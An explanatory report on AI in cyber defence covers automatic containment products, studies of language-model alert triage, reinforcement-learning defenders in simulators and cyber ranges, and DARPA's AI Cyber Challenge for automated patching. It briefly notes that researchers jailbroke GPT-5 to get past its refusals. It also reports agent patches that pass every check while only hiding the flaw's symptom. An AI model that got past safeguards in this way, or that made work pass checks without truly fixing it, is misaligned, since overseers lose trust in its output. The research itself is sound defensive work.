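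In a more recent case, attackers tried to spread ransomware through Group Policy, the Windows mechanism for sending settings to every computer in an organisation. The target was an educational institution with a couple of thousand devices. Microsoft (2026) reports that Defender stopped the attack before the ransomware went out, using a feature called predictive shielding that strengthens the settings on machines the attacker is likely to target next. The seller chose to publish these successes, so they show what the product can do but not how often it succeeds.

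Security staff can mistake a correct automatic response for part of the attack. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that Defender was doing this, so they thought the attack was spreading and called in the organisation's security leadership. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that Defender labels such incidents and that staff can release an account or device from the incident screen, but this only helps if they know to look there.

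CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI Detection Triage handles an earlier step, deciding which alerts are real. It can close low-risk alerts itself and pass others to automated playbooks, and the customer decides which actions need a person. CrowdStrike advertises over 98% accuracy, which it defines in a footnote as agreement with its own analysts. This figure could mean very little, because if 98% of the alerts were harmless, a program that closed every alert would also reach 98% while missing every attack. The company also estimates that the tool saves more than 40 hours of work each week. It calculates this by multiplying the number of alerts by five minutes, so 40 hours corresponds to about 480 alerts.

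In 2025, CrowdStrike added agents that do more of the investigation and response themselves instead of following preset steps (CrowdStrike, 2025). The company argues that the speed of attacks requires this. In *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, Nicole (2026) reports that CrowdStrike executive Adam Meyers said attackers' AI agents now complete full intrusions in minutes, and that the company had tracked 26 such intrusions in 30 days.

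Darktrace, a British company, relies mainly on anomaly detection and uses milder responses. According to the company's description of Darktrace Autonomous Response, the product can block one type of connection from one device, such as file transfers on port 21. It can also restrict a device to its normal behaviour, or "pattern of life". Darktrace describes using this restriction against an attacker who exploited CVE-2025-31324, a known flaw in SAP's business software. The restriction lasted 30 minutes, and the server carried on with its ordinary work.

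A restriction like this does less harm than isolation when the alarm is false, so Darktrace can act on weaker evidence. It also gives less protection against a real attack. An attacker could keep stealing data through a connection that the server uses every day, whereas isolation would stop the theft.

Darktrace customers can also require a person to confirm each action. Darktrace reports that one customer had chosen this setting when a malicious program called XorDDoS infected a device early in the morning. Staff were probably not at work yet, and they quarantined the device only a few hours later. The program tried hundreds of thousands of times to contact its controllers before the customer removed the device from the network, and some of these attempts came after the quarantine. Darktrace says that automatic response would have prevented the attack entirely. The delay is evidence that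 waiting for approval can let an attack continue, but nobody can check Darktrace's claim about what would have happened otherwise, and the company has an interest in making it.

### How well language models investigate alerts

Independent researchers have started to test whether language models can do the analyst's part of this work. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack. They selected 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack, and gave an AI agent tools to search the logs around each one. The agent had to close each alert or send it to an analyst. All the main tests used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, so any differences in results came from how the researchers organised the model's work.

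All five common designs compared missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest, which read the alert, made up to three searches and then decided, did best. Others searched for longer, took a majority vote among three investigations or reviewed their own conclusions, and the worst missed 70.2%.

The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. When none of its searches returned any records, one design closed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. An empty result may mean only that the agent looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Self-review also made one design less accurate, correcting 16 wrong decisions but changing 79 correct ones into errors, usually without retrieving anything new.

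Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. A second agent challenges that conclusion without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence. It may close an alert only if there is evidence of a harmless explanation or the search has been thorough. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents to process.

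Much of the improvement may have come from stricter instructions about evidence rather than from the separate roles. On a subset of 300 alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone performed nearly as well as the full system while using less than a fifth of the computing, and the difference in performance was not statistically significant. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.5 9B, also matched GPT-4.1 on the subset. A ship or field unit could run such a model on its own hardware when it has no connection.

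The test was also easier than it looks, because two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A playbook that sent every alert from those two rules to an analyst and closed the rest would have missed only 2.2% of the attack alerts, with no false positives, which is better than AIDA. Nobody would know to write that playbook in advance, and on a real network such errors are often harmless. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts on a recording with other kinds of attack. In the main test, though, it missed four of the five attack alerts that did not involve probing the website, including one of two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a firm conclusion, but an intruder with administrator rights can do far more harm than one still probing a website.

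Other recent work also divides investigations into steps. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) found in *CORTEX* that several specialised agents produced substantially fewer false positives than a single agent. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes language models that query logs to put an alert in context, following a fixed workflow that gives them less freedom to choose where to look.

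Sorting alerts is easier than working out what an attacker did. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers from Canada's defence research agency to test 11 models on both tasks. The models sorted 135 alerts and investigated 25 incidents, using cases from websites that train junior analysts. GPT-5 sorted 97% to 98% of the alerts correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the investigations. On average, it answered about 82% of the questions about an incident correctly, but it got every answer right in only 8 of the 25 incidents.

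One early mistake often spoiled the rest of an investigation. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious PDF from recorded network traffic could not answer any later questions about the file. For containment, this means a model may correctly recognise an attack and still miss one of the accounts or machines that the attacker controls.

GPT-5 also refused some of the tasks as violations of its usage policy, because they involved malicious code. The researchers had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions, to complete the test. A defender would need to resolve such refusals with the model's supplier before an incident.

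Jajodia and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, as did Tsegai and colleagues in their main tests. Newer models would probably do better. The best score on the incident questions had already risen from 58% with GPT-4o to 82% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. There is less evidence on how models compare with people. Jajodia and colleagues used training material for junior analysts as their standard, and Tsegai and colleagues involved no human analysts. CrowdStrike's agreement rate is a more direct comparison, but it does not show who was right when the software and the analysts disagreed.

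Such an agent is already useful for choosing which alerts an analyst should read. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts. If it kept the same error rates on the parcel company's 1,010 daily alerts, it would send about 21 to an analyst, and nine or ten of those would be real. The analyst could read them all in a morning, and the day's investigations would cost about $110. But if the company connected AIDA directly to a playbook that isolated computers, more than half of the isolations would be mistakes.

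## Agents that choose their own response to an intrusion

Playbooks work well when one alert requires one action. An intrusion that has reached several machines is harder to handle, because the right action on one machine depends on what the attacker is doing on the others. Researchers have therefore built agents that choose each action themselves as the attack develops. Most of these agents have defended only simulated networks, and in the most realistic test so far, agents did much worse than people.

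### Deciding with incomplete information

The parcel company's analyst had to weigh the harm of an intrusion against a night without parcel tracking, and she could not see directly whether an attacker was on the server. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has five parts:

- State: the true condition of the network, such as which machines the attacker controls. The agent cannot read it directly.
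- Observation: the information the agent does receive, mainly alerts. Some are false, and some attacks produce none.
- Action: for example, isolating a machine, restoring it, examining it or waiting.
- Transition: the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action.
- Reward: a score for each step, usually negative, that adds the harm done by the attacker to the service lost through the defence.

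At step t the network is in state s(t). The agent receives an observation o(t), takes an action a(t) and earns a reward r(s(t), a(t)). The next state then follows with probability P(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)). A policy is a rule that turns all the observations and actions so far into the next action. The best policy has the highest expected total reward:

maximise E[r(s(0), a(0)) + r(s(1), a(1)) + … + r(s(T), a(T))]

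Suppose an intruder on the parcel company's server does 10 points of damage an hour. Isolating the server stops the damage but costs 4 points an hour in lost service. Eight hours remain until the morning shift, and the agent puts the probability of a real intrusion at 20%. If an hour's examination always gives the right answer, the options compare like this:

| Option | Expected cost over the night |
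|---|---|
| Wait until morning | 0.2 × 80 = 16 |
| Isolate at once | 8 × 4 = 32 |
| Examine for an hour, then isolate if there is an intruder | 0.2 × (10 + 28) = 7.6 |

When the probability of an intrusion is 20%, examining the server first has the lowest expected loss. Then a second alert arrives, of a kind that accompanies 90% of intrusions and 2% of harmless activity. By Bayes' theorem, the probability rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.016), or about 92%. Examining first now has an expected loss of about 35 points, compared with 32 for isolating the server at once, so the agent should isolate it. The confidence threshold for isolation in this example is 84%, the probability above which isolating at once has the lower expected loss.

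That threshold depends on penalties that people set. If the penalty for an hour without parcel tracking were 1 point instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 47%. An agent that estimates every probability correctly will therefore still make bad decisions if the penalties are badly chosen.

A real network has many machines with several possible actions on each, and the consequences of an action may appear hours later. There are too many options to list in a table, so researchers use software to search for a good policy.

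### Training in a simulator

These agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning. The software starts with more or less random actions, receives a score, and adjusts a neural network so that actions with good results become more likely. This takes many attempts. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, trained each agent for about a million steps, or 2,000 simulated attacks. No organisation can supply that many real break-ins, so the training takes place in a simulator. The joint report by CSET and the Turing Institute credits much of the field's growth to OpenAI's "gym", a common format for simple training environments that cyber researchers later adopted.

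The best-known cyber gym is CybORG. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Britain, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, uses it for a series of competitions. The first dates from August 2021, according to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page. The first two competitions involved a small office network, and the third involved a network of drones. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) reports that the best entries in the third used hand-written rules, and that no efficient learned agent had yet appeared for it.

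Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues (2025) designed the fourth challenge, CAGE 4, to test teams of learned agents, and describe it in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Five agents each defend one part of a network and receive alerts only from that part. Simulated staff try to work and occasionally fall for a phishing message. Restoring a machine takes five steps, during which its users cannot work and the agent cannot start anything else. The score is the sum of penalties over 500 steps, so a perfect defence would score about zero.

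Hand-written rules won again, and the best entry without them finished fifth, as its developers report in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025). Learned agents have since become the standard for comparison. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) re-ran the two that other researchers use most, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, and got average scores of about −191 and −131. Dudman and Bull measured a score of about −6,650 for doing nothing, so both agents prevent nearly all of the simulated harm.

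The 60-point gap between the two agents means much less. If an agent gives a new order while it is still carrying out an action, the simulator silently discards the order, but deducts a point if the order was to restore a machine. Both agents have a check that prevents such orders. When Rice and colleagues switched the checks off, KEEP lost about 100 points and H-MARL lost 146. In paired runs, the gap between them shrank from 51 points to 4. H-MARL carried out exactly the same actions with and without its check, so the network was equally safe in both cases, even though the score more than doubled in size.

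Rice and colleagues also altered the simulated attacker so that it took full control of machines faster, returned more often to machines it already held and spent more of its time doing damage there. Both agents' losses rose about sixfold. Some of that increase came from the attacker being more destructive, but it shows that a score against one scripted opponent predicts little about the score against another. Scores also depend on chance in training. Three new training runs of KEEP, using a repaired version of its training program, ended with scores from −190 to −317.

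### Why an agent fails on a different network

The most basic obstacle is that the agent is built for a fixed number of machines. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) explains that the agent in CAGE 2 receives 52 bits of information, four for each of 13 machines. The same four bits always describe the same machine, and the neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so there is no place for a fourteenth machine. If an administrator replaced a laptop with a database server in the same position, the agent would treat the server as the laptop it had learned about. The list of actions has the same limitation, because each entry applies to a particular machine.

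Dudman and Bull represent the network as a graph, in which machines are points and the relations between them are lines. A neural network designed for graphs condenses this graph into 70 numbers, however many machines it contains. The agent then chooses from five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host". A separate rule selects the machine for that action, starting with any that shows both a suspicious process and a suspicious connection.

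They tested the method in CAGE 4, over 100 simulated attacks per defender:

| Defender | Average score | Improvement on doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6,650 | 0% |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 23% |
| Five standard learned agents | −2,825 | 58% |
| Five graph-based agents | −2,773 | 58% |
| One graph-based agent, copied to all five parts | −2,048 | 69% |

The single agent probably did best because it learned from all five parts of the network. The graph-based agents acted only 6% to 7% of the time, compared with about a third for the standard agents. To train the graph-based agents, Dudman and Bull changed the scoring and made agents wait for each action to finish. A standard agent given only those two changes did just 5% better than taking no action, so the graph and the general actions account for the result.

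However, the single agent had trained on the same five parts of the network that it later defended. The number of machines varied from run to run, but the agent never faced another organisation's network. Its score is also about fifteen times worse than H-MARL's, a gap far too large to attribute to the scoring quirks that Rice and colleagues found. Dudman and Bull point out that the top competition entries were built specifically to win. Their agent gives up considerable performance for flexibility.

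### Britain's programme

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) funded the largest body of work on moving such agents towards military equipment, the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD). The programme ran from March 2022 to March 2025, according to Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025). Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, managed the companies and universities that built the agents. *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, by the defence company QinetiQ, describes the second half of the work, in which QinetiQ provided test environments and measured the agents' performance. ARCD funded more than 100 research tasks with over £20 million, and its stated aspiration was "Full Auto" cyber defence.

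Several tasks involved defending unfamiliar networks. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports that one company trained graph-based agents on 60 layouts of military tactical networks and then had them defend 20 new layouts. Agents from another project trained on a 9-node network and won 88.4% of their games on a 50-node network. A third team moved agents from a simulator to an emulated network, which behaves more like real equipment.

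The programme also ran agents on hardware. The consultancy BMT deployed learned agents on Dstl's stand-in for the system that manages a Royal Navy ship's machinery. Frazer-Nash believes this was a world first for military industrial control systems. Another agent, designed to give "cyber first aid" where no specialist is available, began field trials on a drone. It can trigger containment itself or recommend an action to an operator who is not a cyber expert.

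Frazer-Nash was describing its own programme, and it does not report how often the agents in these hardware trials defended successfully or took a wrong action. A successful deployment shows that an agent can receive data from the equipment and send it commands, but not how often those commands are right.

BAE Systems trained new attackers against the winning agent from CAGE 2 and found that the agent was "highly exploitable", although a later training method made such agents harder to beat. In a separate six-month project, a team tried to scan and repair a handful of virtual machines with planted flaws. The scanner missed several flaws, and the team ran out of time before completing the full remediation process, which proved harder than choosing a response in a game.

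In July 2025 Dstl awarded Frazer-Nash a two-year contract for a successor, Autonomous Defensive Cyber. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) says the project will turn ARCD's ideas into operational tools, with a focus on situational awareness for human users or future teams of people and AI. The nearest practical use is therefore helping people understand an attack, and full autonomy is further off.

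### A test with 37 machines and five people

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested learned agents under more realistic conditions. They used Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range (a network built for testing attacks and defences). Their test had 37 virtual machines, while the earlier tests of this kind that they found had fewer than ten. The machines were set up as an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salary data. Simulated staff sent emails, opened files and used remote desktops, and an administrator occasionally logged in to run commands.

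An automated attacker called Lore had two hours in each run. In its "guided" setting, it took the fastest route to the payroll server. In its "exploratory" setting, it attacked machines more randomly and did far more damage. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds. It could switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network, but it had no command to undo either action.

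The Swedish defence procurement agency, which had designed the scenario, rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). The cost of each step was:

sum of (C + I) for machines under the attacker's control + sum of A for machines switched off + half the sum of A for machines with blocked traffic

For the payroll server, C was 2 and both I and A were 5. The penalty per step was 7 points if an attacker controlled the server, 5 if it was switched off and 2.5 if its traffic was blocked.

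Nyberg and colleagues compared four automated defenders. One did nothing, and another followed a fixed rule that acted on any machine with an alert. The other two had learned in a simulator from 2 million steps. One of these had trained with perfectly accurate alerts. The other had trained with "noise", in which 1% of alerts were false and 1% of attack steps went unreported. Five people with experience of reading logs did the same job using the same two commands. The automated defenders completed 134 runs, about 30 each. These are the average costs, so lower is better:

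| Defender | Guided attacker, no staff | Guided attacker, staff active | Exploratory attacker, no staff | Exploratory attacker, staff active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,904 | 2,883 | 11,020 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 11,586 | 12,157 |
| Learned, accurate alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 12,422 | 14,270 |
| Learned, noisy alerts | 3,214 | 5,812 | 7,779 | 8,597 |
| People | – | 2,956 | – | 2,875 |

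The agent that trained with noise beat the fixed rule in all four conditions, which supports the case for learning. But against the guided attacker, doing nothing beat all the automated defenders. The people also did slightly worse on average than doing nothing, although one of the three who faced this attacker did better. Against the exploratory attacker with staff active, the noise-trained agent's penalty was 21% lower than the penalty for doing nothing, and the people's was 74% lower. Averaged equally across the four conditions, the agent's penalty was only 8% lower than the penalty for doing nothing.

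The agents' main weakness was switching off or blocking too many machines. With the guided attacker and active staff, the noise-trained agent allowed less damage from the attack than the human defenders did (1,655 points against 2,141), but its defensive actions brought a penalty of 4,157 points, compared with 815 for theirs. The agent trained with accurate alerts kept the attacker's damage lowest, but its defence penalty was 11,770 points. It had learned in a simulator where every alert was true, so it acted on the false alerts that ordinary office work produced.

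Nyberg and colleagues estimated that the false-alert rate on the range, per step and for each type of attack step, was 3.3% when staff were active and 1.7% when they were not. Both exceed the 1% used in training. Training with more realistic noise might therefore improve the agent further, and this would be fairly easy to test.

Another organisation could reasonably weigh the costs differently. A military headquarters, for example, might care more about stolen secrets than about lost work. Nyberg and colleagues calculate that, against the guided attacker, attack damage would have to count for about 30% more for any agent to be worth using. That figure fits the averages without staff. With staff active, the same calculation for the noise-trained agent shows that attack damage would have to count for about 3.4 times as much.

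Randomly removing some of a set of three machines before each run made no significant difference to the agents' performance. This was a modest change for a network of 37 machines, but the agents had also never trained on the range itself.

The researchers give a useful list of problems that simulators leave out. An early version of the blocking command also blocked the machine's monitoring software, so the agent stopped receiving alerts from any machine it blocked. Simulated users turned machines back on after the agent had switched them off. Some commands never ran because a queue was full. For several rounds the attacker was broken, and the team credited the defenders with stopping it until they compared the results with doing nothing and found the mistake.

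### A language model that plans the recovery

Reinforcement learning reduces logs to numbers, which discards much of their content, whereas a language model can read the logs directly. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, built an agent on a language model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They trained the model further on 50,000 examples from incident records.

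Their version of the POMDP covers most of remediation. The state consists of six yes-or-no answers: whether the defenders have contained the attack, understood its extent, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, strengthened the system and restored service. The goal is to reach six yeses in the least time. At each step the agent:

1. Estimates the six answers from the logs and guesses the attacker's tactics.
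2. Proposes three possible actions.
3. Simulates three ways the recovery could continue after each action.
4. Chooses the action with the shortest average recovery.
5. Compares the alerts it predicted with those that arrive. If they differ too much, a larger model, GPT-5.2, suggests a better guess about the tactics.

The simulation in step 3 is meant to catch hallucinations, here meaning actions that sound plausible but do not help. Gao and colleagues compared the agent with three general-purpose models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on four collections of recorded incidents. The agent recovered up to 23% faster than the other models and failed about as often. Removing the extra training or the planning made the results much worse. Removing step 5 had less effect, perhaps because most of the plans had only about five actions.

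The 23% is based on assigned units of time, not minutes. Each action counted as one unit, an unnecessary action as two, and a failed plan as 20, so unplugging a server and rebuilding it counted as taking equally long. GPT-5.2 judged which actions were unnecessary, although it had also helped the agent during planning. The incidents were recordings, so no action could change what the attacker did next.

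The agent took an average of 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan. In the QNET case, Microsoft's playbook isolated a computer about two minutes after the first alert, so the agent is too slow for containment. Recovery takes much longer, so a 20-minute wait hardly matters there. It would be sensible to have a playbook isolate the machine and the language model plan the rest. People would still have to carry out some of that plan. In one sample incident in the data, involving ransomware on an old Windows server, the first step is to disconnect the server's network cable.

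### Learned policies compared with language models

In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested learned agents and language-model agents in CAGE 4. Against a range of attackers, a team of learned agents based on KEEP had an average score of −493, and a team using GPT-4o-mini had an average of −2,547. Against one attacker that focused on disrupting services, the language models did worse than no defence at all.

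This comparison favours the learned agents, which had trained on the competition's scoring system. The researchers deliberately did not tell the language models how scoring worked, and warned them in the prompt that restoring a machine disrupts users, which may be why the models avoided it. Each experiment had only two runs. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even then, and current models would probably do much better.

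The learned team was about 104 times faster, finishing an experiment in 45 seconds instead of 78 minutes. But the 78 minutes covered about 5,000 decisions, and roughly one second per decision is fast enough for most containment decisions. Gao and colleagues' agent is far slower because it simulates many possible futures before it acts.

A learned policy takes a lot of work to prepare, since someone has to build a simulator and run millions of steps in it, but it then needs almost no computing to use. Nyberg and colleagues ran theirs on a computer with an ordinary processor and no separate graphics card, which a ship could easily carry. A language model needs no simulator, but every decision takes a lot of computing. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) proposes combining the two by having a small learned agent copy the decisions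 of a large language model. Its tests covered simulated networks of 4 to 12 machines.

Unlike learned policies, language models can give reasons for their actions. Castro and colleagues found that most of these reasons made sense to a security specialist, but some contained errors, such as attributing a warning to the wrong agent. An analyst who reads the reason might catch such a mistake before the action takes effect, but only if the system waits for approval. The stated reason also may not be what led the model to its choice. Nyberg and colleagues tried to explain their learned agent by training a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no rules) to imitate it, but the tree applied only to particular machines and did not capture the general policy.

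Language models should also transfer more easily to new networks, because an extra machine only adds another line of text. *COHORT* (2026) names this as one of their main advantages over learned agents, but *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its researchers knew of no earlier study that had tested the same unmodified models on networks of very different sizes. Britain's programme and Nyberg's range have produced at least some measurements of how learned agents perform on new layouts.

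### The missing evidence from live networks

Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses, in daily operation, a response policy trained by reinforcement learning. CrowdStrike and others sell language-model agents that choose some of their own steps. CrowdStrike's accuracy figure covers only the sorting of alerts and does not measure whether the agents' actions stopped attacks or how much work those actions interrupted.

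Nyberg's result could look worse on a live network, because all 134 runs contained an attack. A defender that checks for alerts every 30 seconds makes more than a million checks a year, and no attacker is present for most of them. Each mistaken shutdown would do as much harm as before, even though doing nothing would have been harmless. But a real organisation could reconnect a machine after a few minutes, which the range did not allow, and this would make mistakes much less harmful. No published test has measured how these two effects balance.

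The attackers in these tests were also programs, and most followed fixed strategies. BAE's experiment suggests that an opponent who studies the defender would do better. None of the agents had to repair the original flaw and keep the service running afterwards. In CAGE 4, for instance, restoring a machine returns it to a known good state, but on a real server that state could still be vulnerable, as the parcel company's backup was.

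Dudman and Bull recommend that their agent first act as an adviser on an emulated network with a real intrusion detector. The same approach would work on a live network, where the agent could record what it would have done while people made the decisions. A few months of these records would give a reliable count of unnecessary shutdowns. They would be much weaker evidence of whether the agent's actions would have stopped an intruder, because the intruder would have been responding to what the people did.

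## Writing a patch automatically

Isolating a machine stops an intruder from spreading but does not fix the flaw that let the intruder in. The owner normally installs the vendor's patch, but if none exists, someone has to write one. AI agents can now do much of this work, often within an hour. Verifying that the patch is correct is harder, because it can pass every available test and still leave the flaw open or break something else.

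### When a known flaw needs a new patch

An organisation may need a newly written patch for any of these reasons:

- No fix yet: the maker has announced the flaw but has not finished a patch.
- Abandoned software: the maker has closed down or dropped the product.
- An old version that has to stay: a regulator may have certified a crane's controls only with version 6 of a program, while the maker fixed the flaw in version 9. Someone must adapt the fix to the older code, which programmers call backporting.
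- In-house code: the organisation wrote the program itself, so there is no outside maker to wait for.

In each case the agent normally needs the source code (the text that programmers write) and the tools that turn it into a working program. Open-source projects publish both, and an organisation has both for its own programs. A customer who buys commercial software usually gets only the machine instructions, which are much harder to change safely. If the maker hasn't released a patch, the customer can usually only apply a workaround or remove the software.

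### From an exploit to a tested change

Suppose the parcel company wrote its own label-printing program in the language C. One function copies a customer's name from a web request and prints it:

```c
int print_name(const char *input, size_t length)
{
    char name[32];
    memcpy(name, input, length);
    name[length] = '\0';
    return print_label(name);
}
```

The third line sets aside 32 bytes of memory, enough for 31 ordinary characters and a zero that marks the end of the text. The fourth line copies the name into that space without checking its length. If an attacker sends 200 characters, the extra ones overwrite the memory next to it, which may hold the address of the instruction the program will run next. By choosing those characters carefully, the attacker may be able to make the program run malicious code. This kind of flaw, called a buffer overflow, is one of the oldest known.

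An agent would repair the function in roughly these steps:

1. Reproduce the flaw. The agent sends a 200-character name to a copy of the program in a sandbox and confirms that it crashes. It builds this copy with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports the line as soon as it touches memory it should not use.
2. Find the cause. Here the crash and the mistake are on the same line, but in larger programs they can be thousands of lines apart.
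3. Draft a change.
4. Compile the program, to make sure that the new code is valid.
5. Rerun the exploit, which should now fail.
6. Run the project's own tests, to see whether ordinary labels still print.
7. Look for side effects. The agent can have a second model compare the old and new code, or use fuzzing, which feeds the program huge numbers of altered inputs to make it crash.

If a check fails, the agent returns to the cause or the draft with the error message. In this case a good repair adds two lines before the copy:

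```c
    char name[32];
    if (length >= sizeof(name))
        return -1;
    memcpy(name, input, length);
```

The function now rejects any name of 32 characters or more and returns an error code.

The first step can be easy for a known flaw, because someone may have published an exploit. If the CVE entry only describes the flaw, the agent has to build its own exploit or work without one, in which case it cannot confirm that the patch stops the attack.

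### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the largest public test of this process in August 2025, as the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source projects such as the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code. Most resembled past flaws but were new, so the language models could not have seen the answers in training. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, systems without language models attacked and repaired custom-built programs in compiled form.

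DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. It gives the patch rate as 68% of the flaws found, but that is the share of all 63. The systems patched 80% of the flaws they found, and this figure is more relevant to known flaws, which don't have to be found first. On average, teams submitted patches within 45 minutes.

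The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws, six in C code and 12 in Java, and 11 patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed the contest's data and the finalists' code, counted 25 flaws and 12 patches.

These totals combine the work of all seven systems. Individual results varied widely:

| System | Final score | Points for proving flaws | Points for patches | Patches accepted |
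|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 31 of 37 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 19 of 24 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 20 of 63 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 14 of 60 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 11 of 11 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1 of 3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability and accuracy decided the ranking. Atlantis kept scoring through all seven phases, while Buttercup stopped working after the third and RoboDuck after the fourth. BugBuster was second best at proving flaws, but a bug in its submission software left it with almost no patches. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 exploits for one flaw, then crashed when it ran out of computing resources.

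Even Atlantis had trouble with large programs. Its own time limit was 30 minutes per flaw, and in one case compiling Wireshark's 4.9 million lines took most of that. About half the planted flaws could be handled with a single basic technique. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied such techniques and did nothing else would have finished in the top three. A company that deploys a system like Atlantis can therefore expect many failures to come from full disks and unusual build tools, and a better language model would not necessarily prevent them.

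The scoring tolerated a lot of mistakes. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw up to two, and both lost value as the deadline approached. The organisers then multiplied each challenge's score by a factor that depended on r, the share of submissions that were accurate:

factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

The scoring rule was lenient, and a team with half its submissions wrong kept 94% of its points. RoboDuck had 43 of its 63 counted patches rejected and still finished third. It lost about 16 points to the accuracy penalty and would otherwise have finished second. Zhang and colleagues found that its invalid patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the system wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. The lenient rule encouraged teams to experiment, but a maintainer, the person who looks after a program's code, would soon stop reading patches from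 a system with that record.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task, which is not the cost per working patch. Zhang and colleagues report that Atlantis used about $103,000 of computing and language-model credit, or roughly $3,300 per accepted patch. That includes the search for flaws, so repairing a known flaw should cost less.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

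Several changes to the parcel company's function would stop the 200-character exploit and pass tests with ordinary names:

| Change | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| Reject names of 32 characters or more | None in this function |
| Reject names of more than 32 characters | A name of exactly 32 characters still writes one byte too far |
| Cut long names to 31 characters | Some labels carry an incomplete name |
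| Reject requests that contain the exploit's exact text | Any other long name still works |

A test suite written before anyone knew of the flaw is unlikely to include a 32-character name. It may not include long names at all, in which case the third change would also pass.

Zhang and colleagues measured how common such patches are. They gave two simple agents a working exploit and a crash report for each of the 63 planted flaws. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, and the other specialised in patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and ran three times per flaw. Two reviewers then read the patches that passed every automatic check.

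| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed the checks | Flaws with a patch that reviewers accepted | Share that only appeared fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 33 | 38% |
| Specialised agent | 57 | 31 | 46% |

An agent with only one attempt per flaw would probably have done worse. Running both agents cost about $340 in total, while the manual review took two person-weeks.

Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent would stop an endless loop by adding a fixed limit on the number of repetitions, leaving the faulty logic in place. Others closed only one of the routes to the flaw. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error that no test checked for. Another removed a line that released memory, so the program would slowly use more and more of it.

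In other cases, the agent knew too little about the program's purpose. Some patches to Wireshark relied on the length declared in a network message when they should have used the length the program had verified. This matters a great deal for security because an attacker can declare any length.

Some of these errors are more serious than others. During an attack, a patch that leaks memory may be far better than no patch, provided someone restarts the program now and then. An incomplete fix will also block the exploit attackers are using today, but it becomes dangerous if staff record the flaw as closed, because they will stop looking for it. An organisation that installs an unreviewed patch in an emergency should keep the flaw on its list of open flaws until someone has read the code.

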